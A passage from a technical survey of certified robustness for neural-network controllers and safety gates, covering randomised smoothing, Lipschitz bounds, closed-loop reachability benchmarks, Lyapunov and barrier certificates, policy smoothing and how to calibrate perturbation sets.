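A direct test would be to raise the Lipschitz gate's cut-off until it also certified 40% of legitimate transactions, then compare how many frauds each gate allowed. Delattre and colleagues do not report this. They compare a certified gate with an ordinary one on 3,000 transactions, 68 of them fraudulent, with each gate approving 37% of the total. Under perturbation, the certified gate allowed 4.4% of the frauds and the ordinary gate 53%, or about 3 and 36 of the 68. Certification therefore helped when both gates approved the same share of transactions, but the result does not show whether smoothing is better than a Lipschitz bound. The certified gate's 3 out of 68 is also compatible with a true rate between about 1.5% and 12%.

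### When the certified controller is not the one that runs

Perfect fidelity to the safety rule doesn't help if the certificate covers a different controller from the one deployed. This can easily happen with randomised smoothing, because the certificate covers only the smoothed network, and people may deploy the original because it is faster and often performs better.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) certifies a smoothed version of the controller but deploys the original. Four simulated robots cross a small grid with obstacles, and each sees only the cells around it. All four use the same network to choose whether to wait or move in one of four directions. The attacks slightly alter what each robot sees. Success is the share of robots that reach their goals in time.

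| Training method | Success without attack | Success in the worst of 21 attack settings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, with a reward for larger radii | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial, then retrained for larger radii | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The radii apply to smoothed versions of the networks, not to the original networks that achieved the success rates. When Ahmed ran the smoothed versions, success without attack fell to about 65%, so he considers them impractical for this task. He presents the radius as an indicator of how smooth the trained network is and states that it is not a guarantee for the deployed controller.

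The radius does not guarantee any particular decision of the original network. Changing the network's action at exactly one input would change what the deployed controller does there, but not the votes or the certificate, because the noise has zero probability of landing on that input. The 77.5% success rate is therefore an experimental result, and a stronger attack might reduce it.

The radius is also an unreliable way to choose between these controllers. The last one in the table has the largest radius but the lowest success, with and without attacks. Ahmed explains that it was retrained on states visited by an earlier controller, so it had no useful training for the different states it then reached itself.

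Randomised smoothing guarantees only the behaviour of the smoothed controller, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to accept that controller's performance. Complete verification and Lipschitz bounds don't require this, because they certify the original network directly.

### Whether certification provides security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their central theorem states that a certificate can belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction, so it does not show whether someone has attacked the input. The network may misclassify an altered input and still certify the wrong answer. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same answer with 75% of the votes. It can certify all its predictions, although they contain no information about the input. They conclude that an operator gets reliable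 information only when a certificate is missing.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is too strong for attacks of limited size. Suppose an attacker moves an input from x0 to x and changes the gate's decision. If the certified radius at x were at least as large as the move, the gate would make the same decision at x0, a contradiction. An altered input that fools the gate must therefore have a certified radius smaller than the distance the attacker moved it. If a gate approves only inputs certified at ε, no error within the declared perturbation set can have caused an approval. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant in this case but point out that it may still be wrong, so their remaining objection concerns fidelity.

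Defenders of certification accept this limit. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require access to the right answer while the model is running, and that no current approach comes close to this. That is true for image recognition, but a written safety rule gives the right answer for every state, so the ambiguity in the theorem does not arise for the exact test.

A second objection is that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows where no successful attack exists, so an attacker can skip that region and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This risk is a good reason for a gate to return its decision without the radius, although the proofs remain valid because the attacker still has to go beyond the certified radius.

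Their broader concern is "security theater". People who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections, especially if they do not know which attacks the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial improvement still makes a model more secure, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the objection that certification tools are currently meant for technical users, who can be expected to understand the limits, and answer that other people in an organisation will also rely on the results. They support this largely by analogy with privacy technology, not with studies of people who operate certified models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

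*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which predates the position paper, argues for certification on the grounds that it ends the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until someone finds a better attack. It also suggests that accuracy, robustness and the ability to certify may not fundamentally conflict.

The card-payment results lend some support to both sides. Even the badly fitted Lipschitz gate approved only 1.5% of the records that a small error could have made unsafe, compared with 99.3% for the ordinary gate, so certification removed nearly all the dangerous approvals. But about one in twelve of the remaining approvals broke the rule, which would surprise an operator who took "certified" to mean "permitted by the rule". Delattre and colleagues therefore call an approval "policy-certified" only when the exact test has checked the safety rule, and "gate-certified"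 otherwise, so an operator can see whether fidelity still needs checking.

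## From one decision to a closed loop

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the readings it receives next. The controller and the system it steers therefore form a closed loop. A certificate for one decision covers a single pass round this loop, so the system can still have an accident even if every decision in a long run has a valid certificate.

### Five certified steps into a dead end

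Suppose a system is safe while its state x lies between −1 and 1. At each step the controller can add a push u of up to 0.05 in either direction, and the next state is

1.1·x + u.

Without a push, any deviation from zero grows by 10% per step. The safety rule permits u at x if the next state is still between −1 and 1. The sensor error is at most ε = 0.01, and the controller does not push until x reaches 0.9.

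| Step | x | Push | Next x | Margin of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0 | 0.726 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.726 | 0 | 0.799 | 0.183 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0 | 0.878 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0 | 0.966 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.966 | −0.05 | 1.013 | none |

An exact test of the rule correctly approves the first five decisions. At step 5 it correctly rejects every possible push, but too late to prevent the exit. Pushing earlier would not have prevented it either, because a full push stops x from growing only if 1.1·x − 0.05 ≤ x, that is, if x is at most 0.5. From 0.6, pushing at full strength from the start only delays the exit until step 17.

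The fault lies in the rule, which checks only one step ahead. A better rule requires the next state to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is an invariant set, because every state in it has some action that keeps the system inside. If every decision satisfies the new rule, the system stays safe indefinitely. However, when the reading is above 0.49, the true state may be above 0.5, so a sound gate rejects even the full push. The developer must show that the loop avoids such readings or provide a fallback for them.

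Finding the invariant set takes one line of algebra when the system has one state variable, but when it has a dozen and a neural controller, most of the work of certifying the closed loop is finding that set and proving that it is invariant.

### Following all the states at once

Instead of looking for an invariant set, one can compute which states the loop can reach. Let g be the closed-loop map, which runs the controller on a state, applies the action and returns the next state. If X0 is the set of possible starting states, the reachable set after one step is X1 = g(X0), after two steps X2 = g(X1), and so on. If none of the sets X1 to XT contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for T steps from every starting state in X0.

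Li and colleagues note that exact reachable sets are intractable for general nonlinear systems with neural controllers. Their verifier computes a box guaranteed to contain X1, using the same linear bounds as for a single decision. It then bounds the successors of that whole box, and repeats. The result is sound, but each box also contains states that the loop can't reach, and the next box has to cover the successors of those states too.

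This excess can grow even when the true set does not. Suppose a loop rotates the state (x1, x2) by 45 degrees at every step. No state moves farther from the origin, but each new upright box must be √2 times as wide as the last to contain the rotated square. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, while the computed box is 16 times as wide.

Bounding the state and the action separately also overestimates the range of next states, because it ignores how the action depends on the state. Suppose the controller of the unstable system pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with u = −0.3·x. The next state is then 0.8·x, so deviations shrink. If x starts between −0.005 and 0.005, a program that bounds the state and the push separately adds 0.0055 and 0.0015 and concludes that the next state is within 0.007 of zero, when the true limit is 0.004. After ten steps, the computed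 limit is 0.145 and the true limit is 0.0005.

Reachability tools are therefore designed to keep this link. Some use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. Others use polynomial zonotopes, sets with curved sides that also record how the variables depend on each other. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps, but each piece needs its own run.

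### Twelve loops in competition

VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation. Its counterpart for closed loops is a category of ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a friendly competition and does not rank the tools. In 2026 four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand units.

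| Benchmark | Decisions in a row | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps its distance | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches its altitude | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| The same, trained on sets of states | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
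| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart balances a pole | 500 | proved for a smaller start, 227 s | unknown | no result |

The benchmarks contain 23 problems in all, since some include more than one. Between them, these three tools settled 21, proving 14 and finding violations in seven. Only the docking and pole-balancing problems remained unsettled in their full form.

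The excess builds up in both open problems. In the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its computed set grows until it is useless. The pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to pass the computed set through the network 500 times. CORA succeeded only after the range of each starting value was reduced to 40% of its original width. Similarly, JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting range one hundredth as wide in each direction.

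Results on the obstacle benchmark are somewhat encouraging. The benchmark has two controllers of the same size for the same task, one trained on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. As with Lipschitz networks, training a network to be certifiable matters as much as the method that computes the certificate.

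In another closed-loop benchmark, a relative of the ACAS Xu networks issues an advisory every second for ten seconds. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with an advisory, but the tools checked only fixed strategies, such as always choosing the middle one. For that strategy, the tools proved safety for the two slower initial descents and found violations for the two faster ones. In the fastest case, no controller could have kept the aircraft safe. It starts 29 to 33 feet from the forbidden zone around an intruder and descends towards it at 28.5 feet per second. Even with the strongest upward acceleration in the model, a third of g, the aircraft would descend another 37 feet before levelling off. Like the state 0.6 above, this initial state lies outside every safe invariant set.

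The verdict also depends on how a tool models timing. In the competition's standard loop, the controller acts at fixed intervals and holds each action until the next. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, whereas immrax found a violation with the same network. Sasaki and colleagues attribute such differences to the two timing models.

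The set of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became up to 3.5 times faster. Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifiers can analyse much larger networks in isolation.

### A Lyapunov function replaces many steps with one

A reachable-set proof ends at its time horizon. A Lyapunov function has no horizon, because it reduces the whole future to a condition on a single step. It assigns each state x a number V(x), a kind of energy, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If each step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ,

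V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

then V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target. The condition must hold on an invariant set, since otherwise the state could move to a place where nobody has checked it.

This creates a practical problem, because verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept boxes, and a box is rarely invariant. The natural invariant sets have the form V(x) < ρ, and their shape depends on V. Li and colleagues solve the problem by checking an "or" condition over a box B that surrounds the set. For every x in B, at least one of these must hold:

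- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) lies in B.
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The second condition exempts states outside the set of interest. For a state inside it, the first condition makes V fall, so the next state also has V below ρ and remains in the box. The set is therefore invariant, and the same check proves both invariance and convergence. To turn it into one inequality, write r(x) for the distance by which g(x) lies inside the box, negative if it lies outside. The verifier then has to prove that

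max( min( (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(g(x)), r(x) ), V(x) − ρ ) ≥ 0

for all x in B. The left-hand side combines the controller, the model of the system and V into one function, which the verifier bounds and splits like any other.

The unstable system illustrates the "or". Suppose the controller pushes back with −0.3·x up to its limit of 0.05, which two ReLU units can compute. We use V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.05, ρ = 0.33 and the box from −1 to 1.

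| x | Next x | 0.95·V(x) − V(next x) | V(x) − ρ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.015 | −0.23 | 0.015 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.005 | −0.03 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A verifier that required a decrease over the whole box would fail at 0.60, where the energy rises. With the exemption, the proof succeeds for all states within 0.33 of zero. A smaller κ brings the proven region closer to the true limit of 0.5. For example, κ = 0.01 allows ρ = 0.45. At x = 0 both sides of the decrease condition are zero, so a verifier that proves strict inequalities needs a small tolerance there.

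The same idea covers sensor errors that recur at every step. If an error can raise the next V by at most ν, then V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν, and V never exceeds ρ as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. In the example, a reading error of 0.01 changes the push by at most 0.003, so ν/κ = 0.003/0.05 = 0.06, well below 0.33. The loop is therefore safe for any sequence of such errors, and x eventually settles within about 0.06 of zero. Li and colleagues give a more general theorem, in which the verifier bounds the state and the disturbance together.

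Developers still have to find V. They often train it as a second network alongside the controller, and the verifier then has to handle both networks.

### Barrier functions and the gate

If the system has to stay safe but need not reach a target, a barrier function is enough. It is a function h that is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero on its boundary. In continuous time, let f(x) be the direction and speed in which the closed loop moves the state. The set is invariant if

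∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α·h(x)

for some α > 0 and every x in the set. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, so the state cannot cross the boundary.

A control barrier function requires only that, at each state, at least one available action satisfies the inequality. If the gate allows only actions that satisfy it, each decision keeps the system in the invariant set. Testing single decisions is then enough to show safety over time, because the inequality already accounts for the future. If the controller acts at intervals, an extra margin must cover what happens between actions.

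Proving that a trained h is a valid barrier is harder than bounding a network's output, because the condition involves the gradient of h. A ReLU network has no gradient where two of its flat pieces meet. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, derive an exact condition for these networks. On each flat piece, h equals w·x + b. The set is invariant if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at all boundary points in every piece that the boundary properly crosses, which means that the motion at the boundary never points outwards.

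Ren and colleagues' algorithm finds one piece of the boundary by repeatedly halving the segment between a safe and an unsafe point. It then moves to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the whole boundary, checking the condition on each one. Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a violation proves that the barrier is invalid. The algorithm gave a definite answer in all 24 test cases. The earlier method they compared it with verified only five, all for a system with two state variables, and returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the rest.

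The running time still depends mainly on the number of state variables. A barrier with two layers of 12 units for a six-variable system took 144 times as long as one with two layers of 64 units for a two-variable system.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verify smooth networks with tanh units. They extend the linear bounds from the network's output to its gradient, combine these with bounds on the system's motion, and split the state space wherever the result is inconclusive. Their condition is sufficient but not exact. They compared the method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, on the same networks.

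| Hidden layers of the barrier | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | timed out |

The method verified all six barriers in the paper on a modest graphics card. The hardest took 36 minutes and required three million pieces, although its network had only two layers of 64 units. These times are acceptable because a developer runs the proof once, before deployment.

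All of these proofs need equations for the system as well as the controller's weights. If the real aircraft or robot behaves differently from its equations, the proof covers it only if the disturbance term is large enough to include the difference.

### How an error grows from step to step

A Lipschitz argument compares two runs of the same loop. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map g, and suppose two runs start a distance e apart.

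1. After one step, they are at most K·e apart.
2. The second step multiplies this distance by at most K again, giving K²·e.
3. After T steps, they are at most K^T·e apart.

If the sensor adds a new error at every step, and each error can move the next state by up to c, the distance d grows according to d(t + 1) ≤ K·d(t) + c. Starting from zero, this adds up to at most

c·(1 + K + … + K^(T−1)) = c·(K^T − 1)/(K − 1),

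or c·T if K = 1. The results after 50 steps with e = c = 0.01 are as follows.

| K | One initial error | A new error at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 1.17 | 11.6 |

With K = 0.95, the total error stays below 0.01/0.05 = 0.20 however long the loop runs. With K = 1.10, an initial error that no single-step test would flag can grow to more than half the width of the example system's safe range within 50 steps.

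The easiest way to bound K is from the parts of the loop. If the next state changes at most Lx times as fast as the current state and Lu times as fast as the action, and the controller has Lipschitz constant L, then K ≤ Lx + Lu·L. This bound adds the two effects as if the controller pushed the state further out. In the unstable example with u = −0.3·x, it gives 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4, although the true constant is 0.8. The bound can never show that errors shrink when Lx is above 1, as it is for the systems that most need a controller.

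A constraint on L can also conflict with the controller's task. The controller in the example needs a slope of at least 0.1 to stop deviations from growing. Training that forced L below 0.1 would make each decision very insensitive to sensor errors but leave the loop unstable.

Bounding g as a whole avoids the false addition, because the bound then accounts for the push opposing the deviation. Measuring distance differently may also help. Some stable loops stretch straight-line distances for a few steps before shrinking them, but shrink every distance at each step under a suitable measure, called a contraction metric. Li and colleagues turn the test for such a metric into another inequality over a box, with pairs of nearby states as its input.

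### Small gain, and the reward lost to errors

The small-gain condition, a classical result in control theory, needs less information about the system. Suppose the uncontrolled system amplifies its input by a factor of at most γ over a whole run, and the controller amplifies its readings by at most L. A disturbance that travels once round the loop then grows by at most γ·L. If

γ·L < 1,

each trip makes it smaller, and the loop is stable.

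For a system with next state 0.5·x + u, a constant input u pushes x towards 2u, so γ = 2. Any controller with L below 0.5 therefore keeps the loop stable, whatever its weights. If L = 0.3 and readings are wrong by up to 0.01, a state that starts within 0.3 × 0.01/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.015 of zero stays within that distance.

This condition suits networks trained with a fixed Lipschitz constant, but it does not account for the direction of the controller's response. The controller u = −0.6·x would bring the state almost to zero in one step, yet it fails the test because 2 × 0.6 exceeds 1. An unstable system also has no finite γ, but a developer can first stabilise it with a simple linear controller and let the network add only a correction. In the example with growth factor 1.1, the linear controller −0.6·x leaves 0.5·x, so the network can add any correction with L below 0.5, if the actuator is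 strong enough.

Error growth also limits how much reward a reinforcement-learning controller can lose. Suppose the reward at each step depends on the state with Lipschitz constant R, and a reward t steps ahead counts with weight γ^t, where γ now denotes the discount factor. An initial error e then reduces the total by at most

R·e·(1 + γK + (γK)² + …) = R·e/(1 − γK),

provided that γK is below 1. With K = 1.1, γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the loss is at most R, a finite amount. Yet the two runs may move apart without limit. The discount makes late divergence count for little, so a small loss of reward is no evidence that the system stays in its safe range.

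### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

Wind, friction and traffic make many systems random, and no controller can then promise to succeed every time. A reach-avoid specification instead requires the system to reach a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least ρ. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, verify this with a reach-avoid supermartingale, a random counterpart of a Lyapunov function. It is a non-negative function V with three properties:

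- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, each step reduces V on average by at least a fixed amount, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ).

For the system to become unsafe, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ). A non-negative quantity that falls on average has a probability of at most 1 − ρ of growing by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.99, V would have to rise a hundredfold, which happens in at most 1% of runs. The system also can't stay between the two regions forever, because V would eventually have to become negative.

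The verifier checks the average decrease at the centre of each cell in a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the rest of the cell. At a cell of size τ, the decrease must exceed τ·K, where

K = LV·Lf·(L + 1)

combines the constants of V, the system and the controller. (This K is not the closed-loop constant above.) Badings and colleagues found that this step breaks down when ρ is close to 1. V has to climb from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so its own constant LV must be at least 1/(1 − ρ) − 1 divided by the distance between them.

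With ρ = 99.9999% and a distance of 1, LV is at least 999,999. If Lf and L are both 1, K is about two million. Where V is around 1, V can't fall by more than about 1, so the cells must be less than one two-millionth of a unit wide. In two dimensions, this requires about four trillion cells per unit of area. Loose bounds on the two networks increase the number further.

The remedy is to train a network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm has to rise only from 0 to log(1/(1 − ρ)), so for the same ρ the smallest possible constant drops from 999,999 to 13.8. The decrease condition becomes harder to meet, but Badings and colleagues report that the benefit outweighs this in practice. They also tighten the network bounds with weighted norms and refine the grid only where necessary. Together these changes let them verify specifications with ρ as high as 99.9999%.

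### An adversary who reacts

A smoothed controller adds Gaussian noise to every reading, but we cannot limit how much an attack on all the readings could change the outcome by treating the whole episode as one long input and applying the theorem for a single decision. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain why in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

In the proof for one decision, the attack shifts the centre of the noise by a fixed error δ. In an episode, an attacker can watch the first action before altering the second reading. The first action depends on the first noise sample, so the second alteration can depend on that sample too. For example, the attacker might raise the second reading if the first noise value was positive and lower it otherwise. This shifts the two halves of the joint noise distribution in opposite directions. The result is no longer a shifted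 Gaussian, so the proof's comparison with a half-space does not apply.

Certifying every action separately would avoid the problem, because if no action can change, the episode and its reward stay the same. But the guarantee for the total reward is lost as soon as one action fails its test, even if that action hardly matters. In the video game Pong, for example, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, a wrong move is harmless while the ball is travelling away.

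Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly. They give the attacker a budget B for the whole episode, such that the squared lengths of all the alterations add up to at most B². The attacker can distribute this budget freely and react to everything that has happened so far. The proof shows that reacting does not help in the worst case:

1. An attacker who acts at random is no stronger than the best attacker who follows a fixed plan for reacting to events.
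2. Over all possible controllers and environments, the worst such plan does no more damage than spending the whole budget on one component of the first reading.
3. That attack shifts a Gaussian by a fixed amount B, so the half-space argument applies again.

The reason is that the noise at each step is independent of the past. Whatever direction the attacker chooses for the next alteration, the noise along that direction is still Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If an episode reaches a given reward with probability p without an attack, it reaches the same reward under attack with probability at least

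Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the formula for a single decision, with the episode budget in place of ε. Applying it at every reward level gives a lower bound on the expected reward.

The controller needs only one noisy run per step, without a vote. The repeated sampling happens before deployment instead, when the developer runs many noisy episodes to estimate p. Kumar and colleagues tested this on four standard tasks. For Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart, the lower bounds they proved exceeded the average reward of undefended controllers under an actual attack.

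The shared budget becomes restrictive in long episodes. A sensor that is wrong by ε at each of T steps uses ε·√T of it. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.10 and p = 0.95, the guarantee declines as follows:

| Steps | Budget used | Guaranteed probability of the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.224 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.06 |

The Lyapunov condition tolerated a similar error indefinitely because it relied on the loop correcting itself. Policy smoothing treats the environment as a black box, so its guarantee must also cover environments where an early mistake is never corrected.

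### Training for a larger certified radius

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) addresses this decline. It describes a trade-off in which the certified expected reward drops rapidly to zero as the certified radius grows. The reward is lower even at radius zero, because noise makes the controller perform significantly worse. The paper proposes a training method, CAMP, which expresses the radius as a function of the expected reward the developer wants to guarantee, then trains the controller to enlarge that radius. CAMP applies to controllers that choose from a list of actions and learn by deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action.

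The formula for policy smoothing shows how much such training can gain. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the developer wants an expected reward of at least 0.5 under attack. The largest attack budget for which this is guaranteed is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and p is the success rate under noise. Training can raise p without changing σ. With σ = 0.2, raising p from 95% to 99% increases the budget from 0.33 to 0.47. Doubling σ at a fixed p would double the budget, but more noise usually lowers p.

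### Average reward, sampled success and guaranteed safety

A controller with a certified bound on expected reward can still fail regularly. Suppose a balancing task pays one point per step for 200 steps, and a certificate guarantees an average of 190 points. Every episode might last 190 steps, or 5% of episodes might fail immediately and the rest last all 200 steps.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of an episode, including "no unsafe state occurred", so it can also bound the probability of an accident, though never with certainty. If 10,000 noisy test episodes are all safe, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p, the probability that a noisy episode is safe, is at least 0.99931. Against an attacker with budget B = σ, the guarantee falls to at least 0.986, so up to 14 in every 1,000 episodes could still be unsafe.

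A success rate estimated from sampled episodes without a smoothing theorem holds only for the conditions sampled and does not cover attacks. Ahmed's ordinary robot controller, for example, nearly always succeeded without an attack but almost never did in the worst attack setting.

Sampling also becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Supporting a success rate of at least 99.9999% with 95% confidence would take about three million episodes without a failure. Badings and colleagues prove this success rate for systems whose equations and random disturbances they know. Simulation does not need equations in a form that a verifier can handle.

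Only an invariant set or a reachable-set proof rules out unsafe states in every episode, simulated or not. For the double pendulum in ARCH-COMP, all three tools that hold the action constant between steps showed that the controller labelled "more robust" violates its specification. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach started from one extreme corner of the permitted states. CORA searches for violations with random simulations, then confirms them with a reachability computation because ordinary simulations are not sound.

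## Perturbation sets, norms and rounding error

A certificate, whether for one decision or a whole run, holds only if the true input lies in the perturbation set and the computer's arithmetic matches the arithmetic assumed in the proof. The developer chooses the set's size and shape, and the hardware determines the arithmetic. If the size, shape or arithmetic is wrong, an approved action can be unsafe even though every step of the proof is correct.

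### Measuring ε

Delattre and colleagues estimated ε by injecting faults into the software that assembles records for their gates. They injected each kind of fault 4,000 times and measured how much the numbers in the record changed. After the system's usual integrity and freshness checks, the 95th percentile of the errors was between 0.079 and 0.095, so they set ε to 0.10.

This estimate depends heavily on those checks. Before the checks, small random errors stayed within 0.10 in 99.8% of cases, but values from an out-of-date cache did so in only about 64%. The share was 13% to 18% when the software swapped two fields, and at most 1% when it fetched a record under the wrong key. A system with weaker checks would need a much larger ε, or its certificates would often cover the wrong inputs.

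A 95th percentile also leaves up to 5% of errors above it. A sound certificate for the safety rule excludes false allows inside the set, so

probability of a false allow ≤ probability of an error outside the set.

With ε at the 95th percentile, the right-hand side is about 5%. Smoothing allows a much smaller error probability for sampling, 0.1%, so a developer who wants a stronger guarantee may gain more from studying the sensor than from drawing more samples.

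The estimate can hold for new data from the same system. Delattre and colleagues repeated the calibration with Marble, a decision engine for fraud and money-laundering checks, and obtained ε = 0.052 from half of their data. On the other half, 0.6% of the faults that the budget was meant to cover both changed the engine's decision and fell outside the set, compared with 20.7% of the faults left to other checks.

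### When the data are old

An ε measured on fresh data can become too small within seconds. Delattre and colleagues compared payment records from the same card at different times to measure how far the numbers drift while a record waits. The 95th percentile of the drift passed 0.10 after about 10 seconds, but the exact time is uncertain because few records were that close together in time. They kept ε at 0.10 and measured how often the whole system approved something unsafe.

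| Age of the data | 95th percentile of the drift | False allows in the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.174 | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.239 | 3.4% |
| 6 hours | 0.292 | 5.8% |
| 120 days | 0.306 | 7.1% |

At every data age, the certificates gave false allows only for records that had drifted out of the declared set. A finer series of measurements gave false-allow rates of 3% to 5% for data between 30 and 90 seconds old, so the rate after one minute is uncertain by a factor of about two. Delattre and colleagues found no usable age limit under a minute that kept false allows below 1%, and recommend recalculating the scores at the moment of decision.

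Robots have the same problem on a shorter timescale. If a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second, a distance reading that is 50 milliseconds old is wrong by half a metre. The perturbation set must cover this delay as well as the sensor's own error.

### Too small or too large

Setting ε too small is most dangerous for backends without slack. An exact test approves decisions with margins just above ε, so an error slightly larger than ε can make them unsafe. Delattre and colleagues measured this by certifying decisions exactly for ε = 0.10 and then applying worst-case errors of 0.11. These errors made 4.6% of certified approvals unsafe in finance and 8.3% in server monitoring. At an error of 0.50, nearly all were unsafe.

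The slack in the half-margin gate from the Lipschitz section gives some protection against errors larger than ε. When ε = 0.10, the gate approves only margins above 0.20, so its approvals remain safe for errors up to 0.20. This protection depends on the gate being conservative where it is needed, whereas an exact test with a larger ε provides it directly.

Increasing ε has the opposite effect on the ranking, because the methods with slack lose coverage faster. With ε = 0.174, the value for minute-old data, points A and B of the running example are still safe over the whole ball, so the exact test allows both. The half-margin gate needs a margin above 0.348, and smoothing with τ = 0.90 and σ = 0.10 needs 0.302 even with unlimited samples, so each allows only A. With ε = 0.239, the exact test still allows both points, but the half-margin gate allows neither. Smoothing would still allow A with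 unlimited samples, but with 10,000 samples it can certify a radius of at most 0.192 at this noise level.

Frequent refusals can also be a reason to reduce ε. When Delattre and colleagues deliberately chose inputs close to the boundary, the share of refusals rose from 41% to 99%. No unsafe action got through, but an attacker could make such a gate useless in this way. Reducing ε to 0.02 lowered the refusals to 75% but left errors between 0.02 and 0.10 uncovered.

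### Balls and boxes

When there are many inputs, the choice between a ball and a box matters as much as the size of the set. Suppose each of d inputs can be wrong by up to r. At a corner of the box, every input is wrong by the full r, so the corner's distance from the centre is

√(r² + r² + … + r²) = r·√d.

A ball that covers the box needs a radius of at least r·√d, so a certificate for a ball of radius R covers the box only if r is at most R/√d.

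| Number of inputs | √d | Ball needed for a tolerance of 0.10 per input | Tolerance per input covered by a ball of radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.001 |

The conversion loses a factor of two with four physical measurements and a factor of 100 with 10,000 inputs, the number in a grey image of only 100 × 100 pixels.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this conversion to compare tools built for perturbation sets of different shapes. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, a ball of radius 0.3 contains a box with a tolerance of 0.0107, or 2.7 of the 255 steps between black and white. For colour images with 3,072 values, a ball of radius 0.141 contains a box with a tolerance of 0.00254. This is 0.65 of a step, so the box contains no other image that an 8-bit file can store.

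#### Which backends can handle a box

The exact test for affine rules doesn't need the conversion, because it has a formula for each shape. Take a rule that limits one of 10,000 inputs to at most 1, where each input may be wrong by up to 0.10. The box test adds 0.10 to that input, while a test over the enclosing ball adds 10, because the ball allows an error of 10 in that input alone.

Network verifiers also handle boxes well, since their bounding step starts from a range for each input. They handle balls less well. If a verifier replaces a ball of radius ε with the box around it, the box's corners lie ε·√d from the centre, and the verifier may reject a decision because of an input far outside the ball.

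Lipschitz networks are usually built for straight-line distance. Each row of an orthogonal matrix has length 1, but the absolute values in a row of n weights can add up to √n. A layer that never stretches straight-line distance can therefore stretch the largest change in any one input by a factor of √n, and this can happen again in every layer. Converting the finished certificate introduces the factor √d only once. Alternatively, the network can be trained under a different constraint, such as keeping the sum of the absolute weights in each row at most 1. Murray leaves certificates for boxes to future work.

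#### A set that fits the faults

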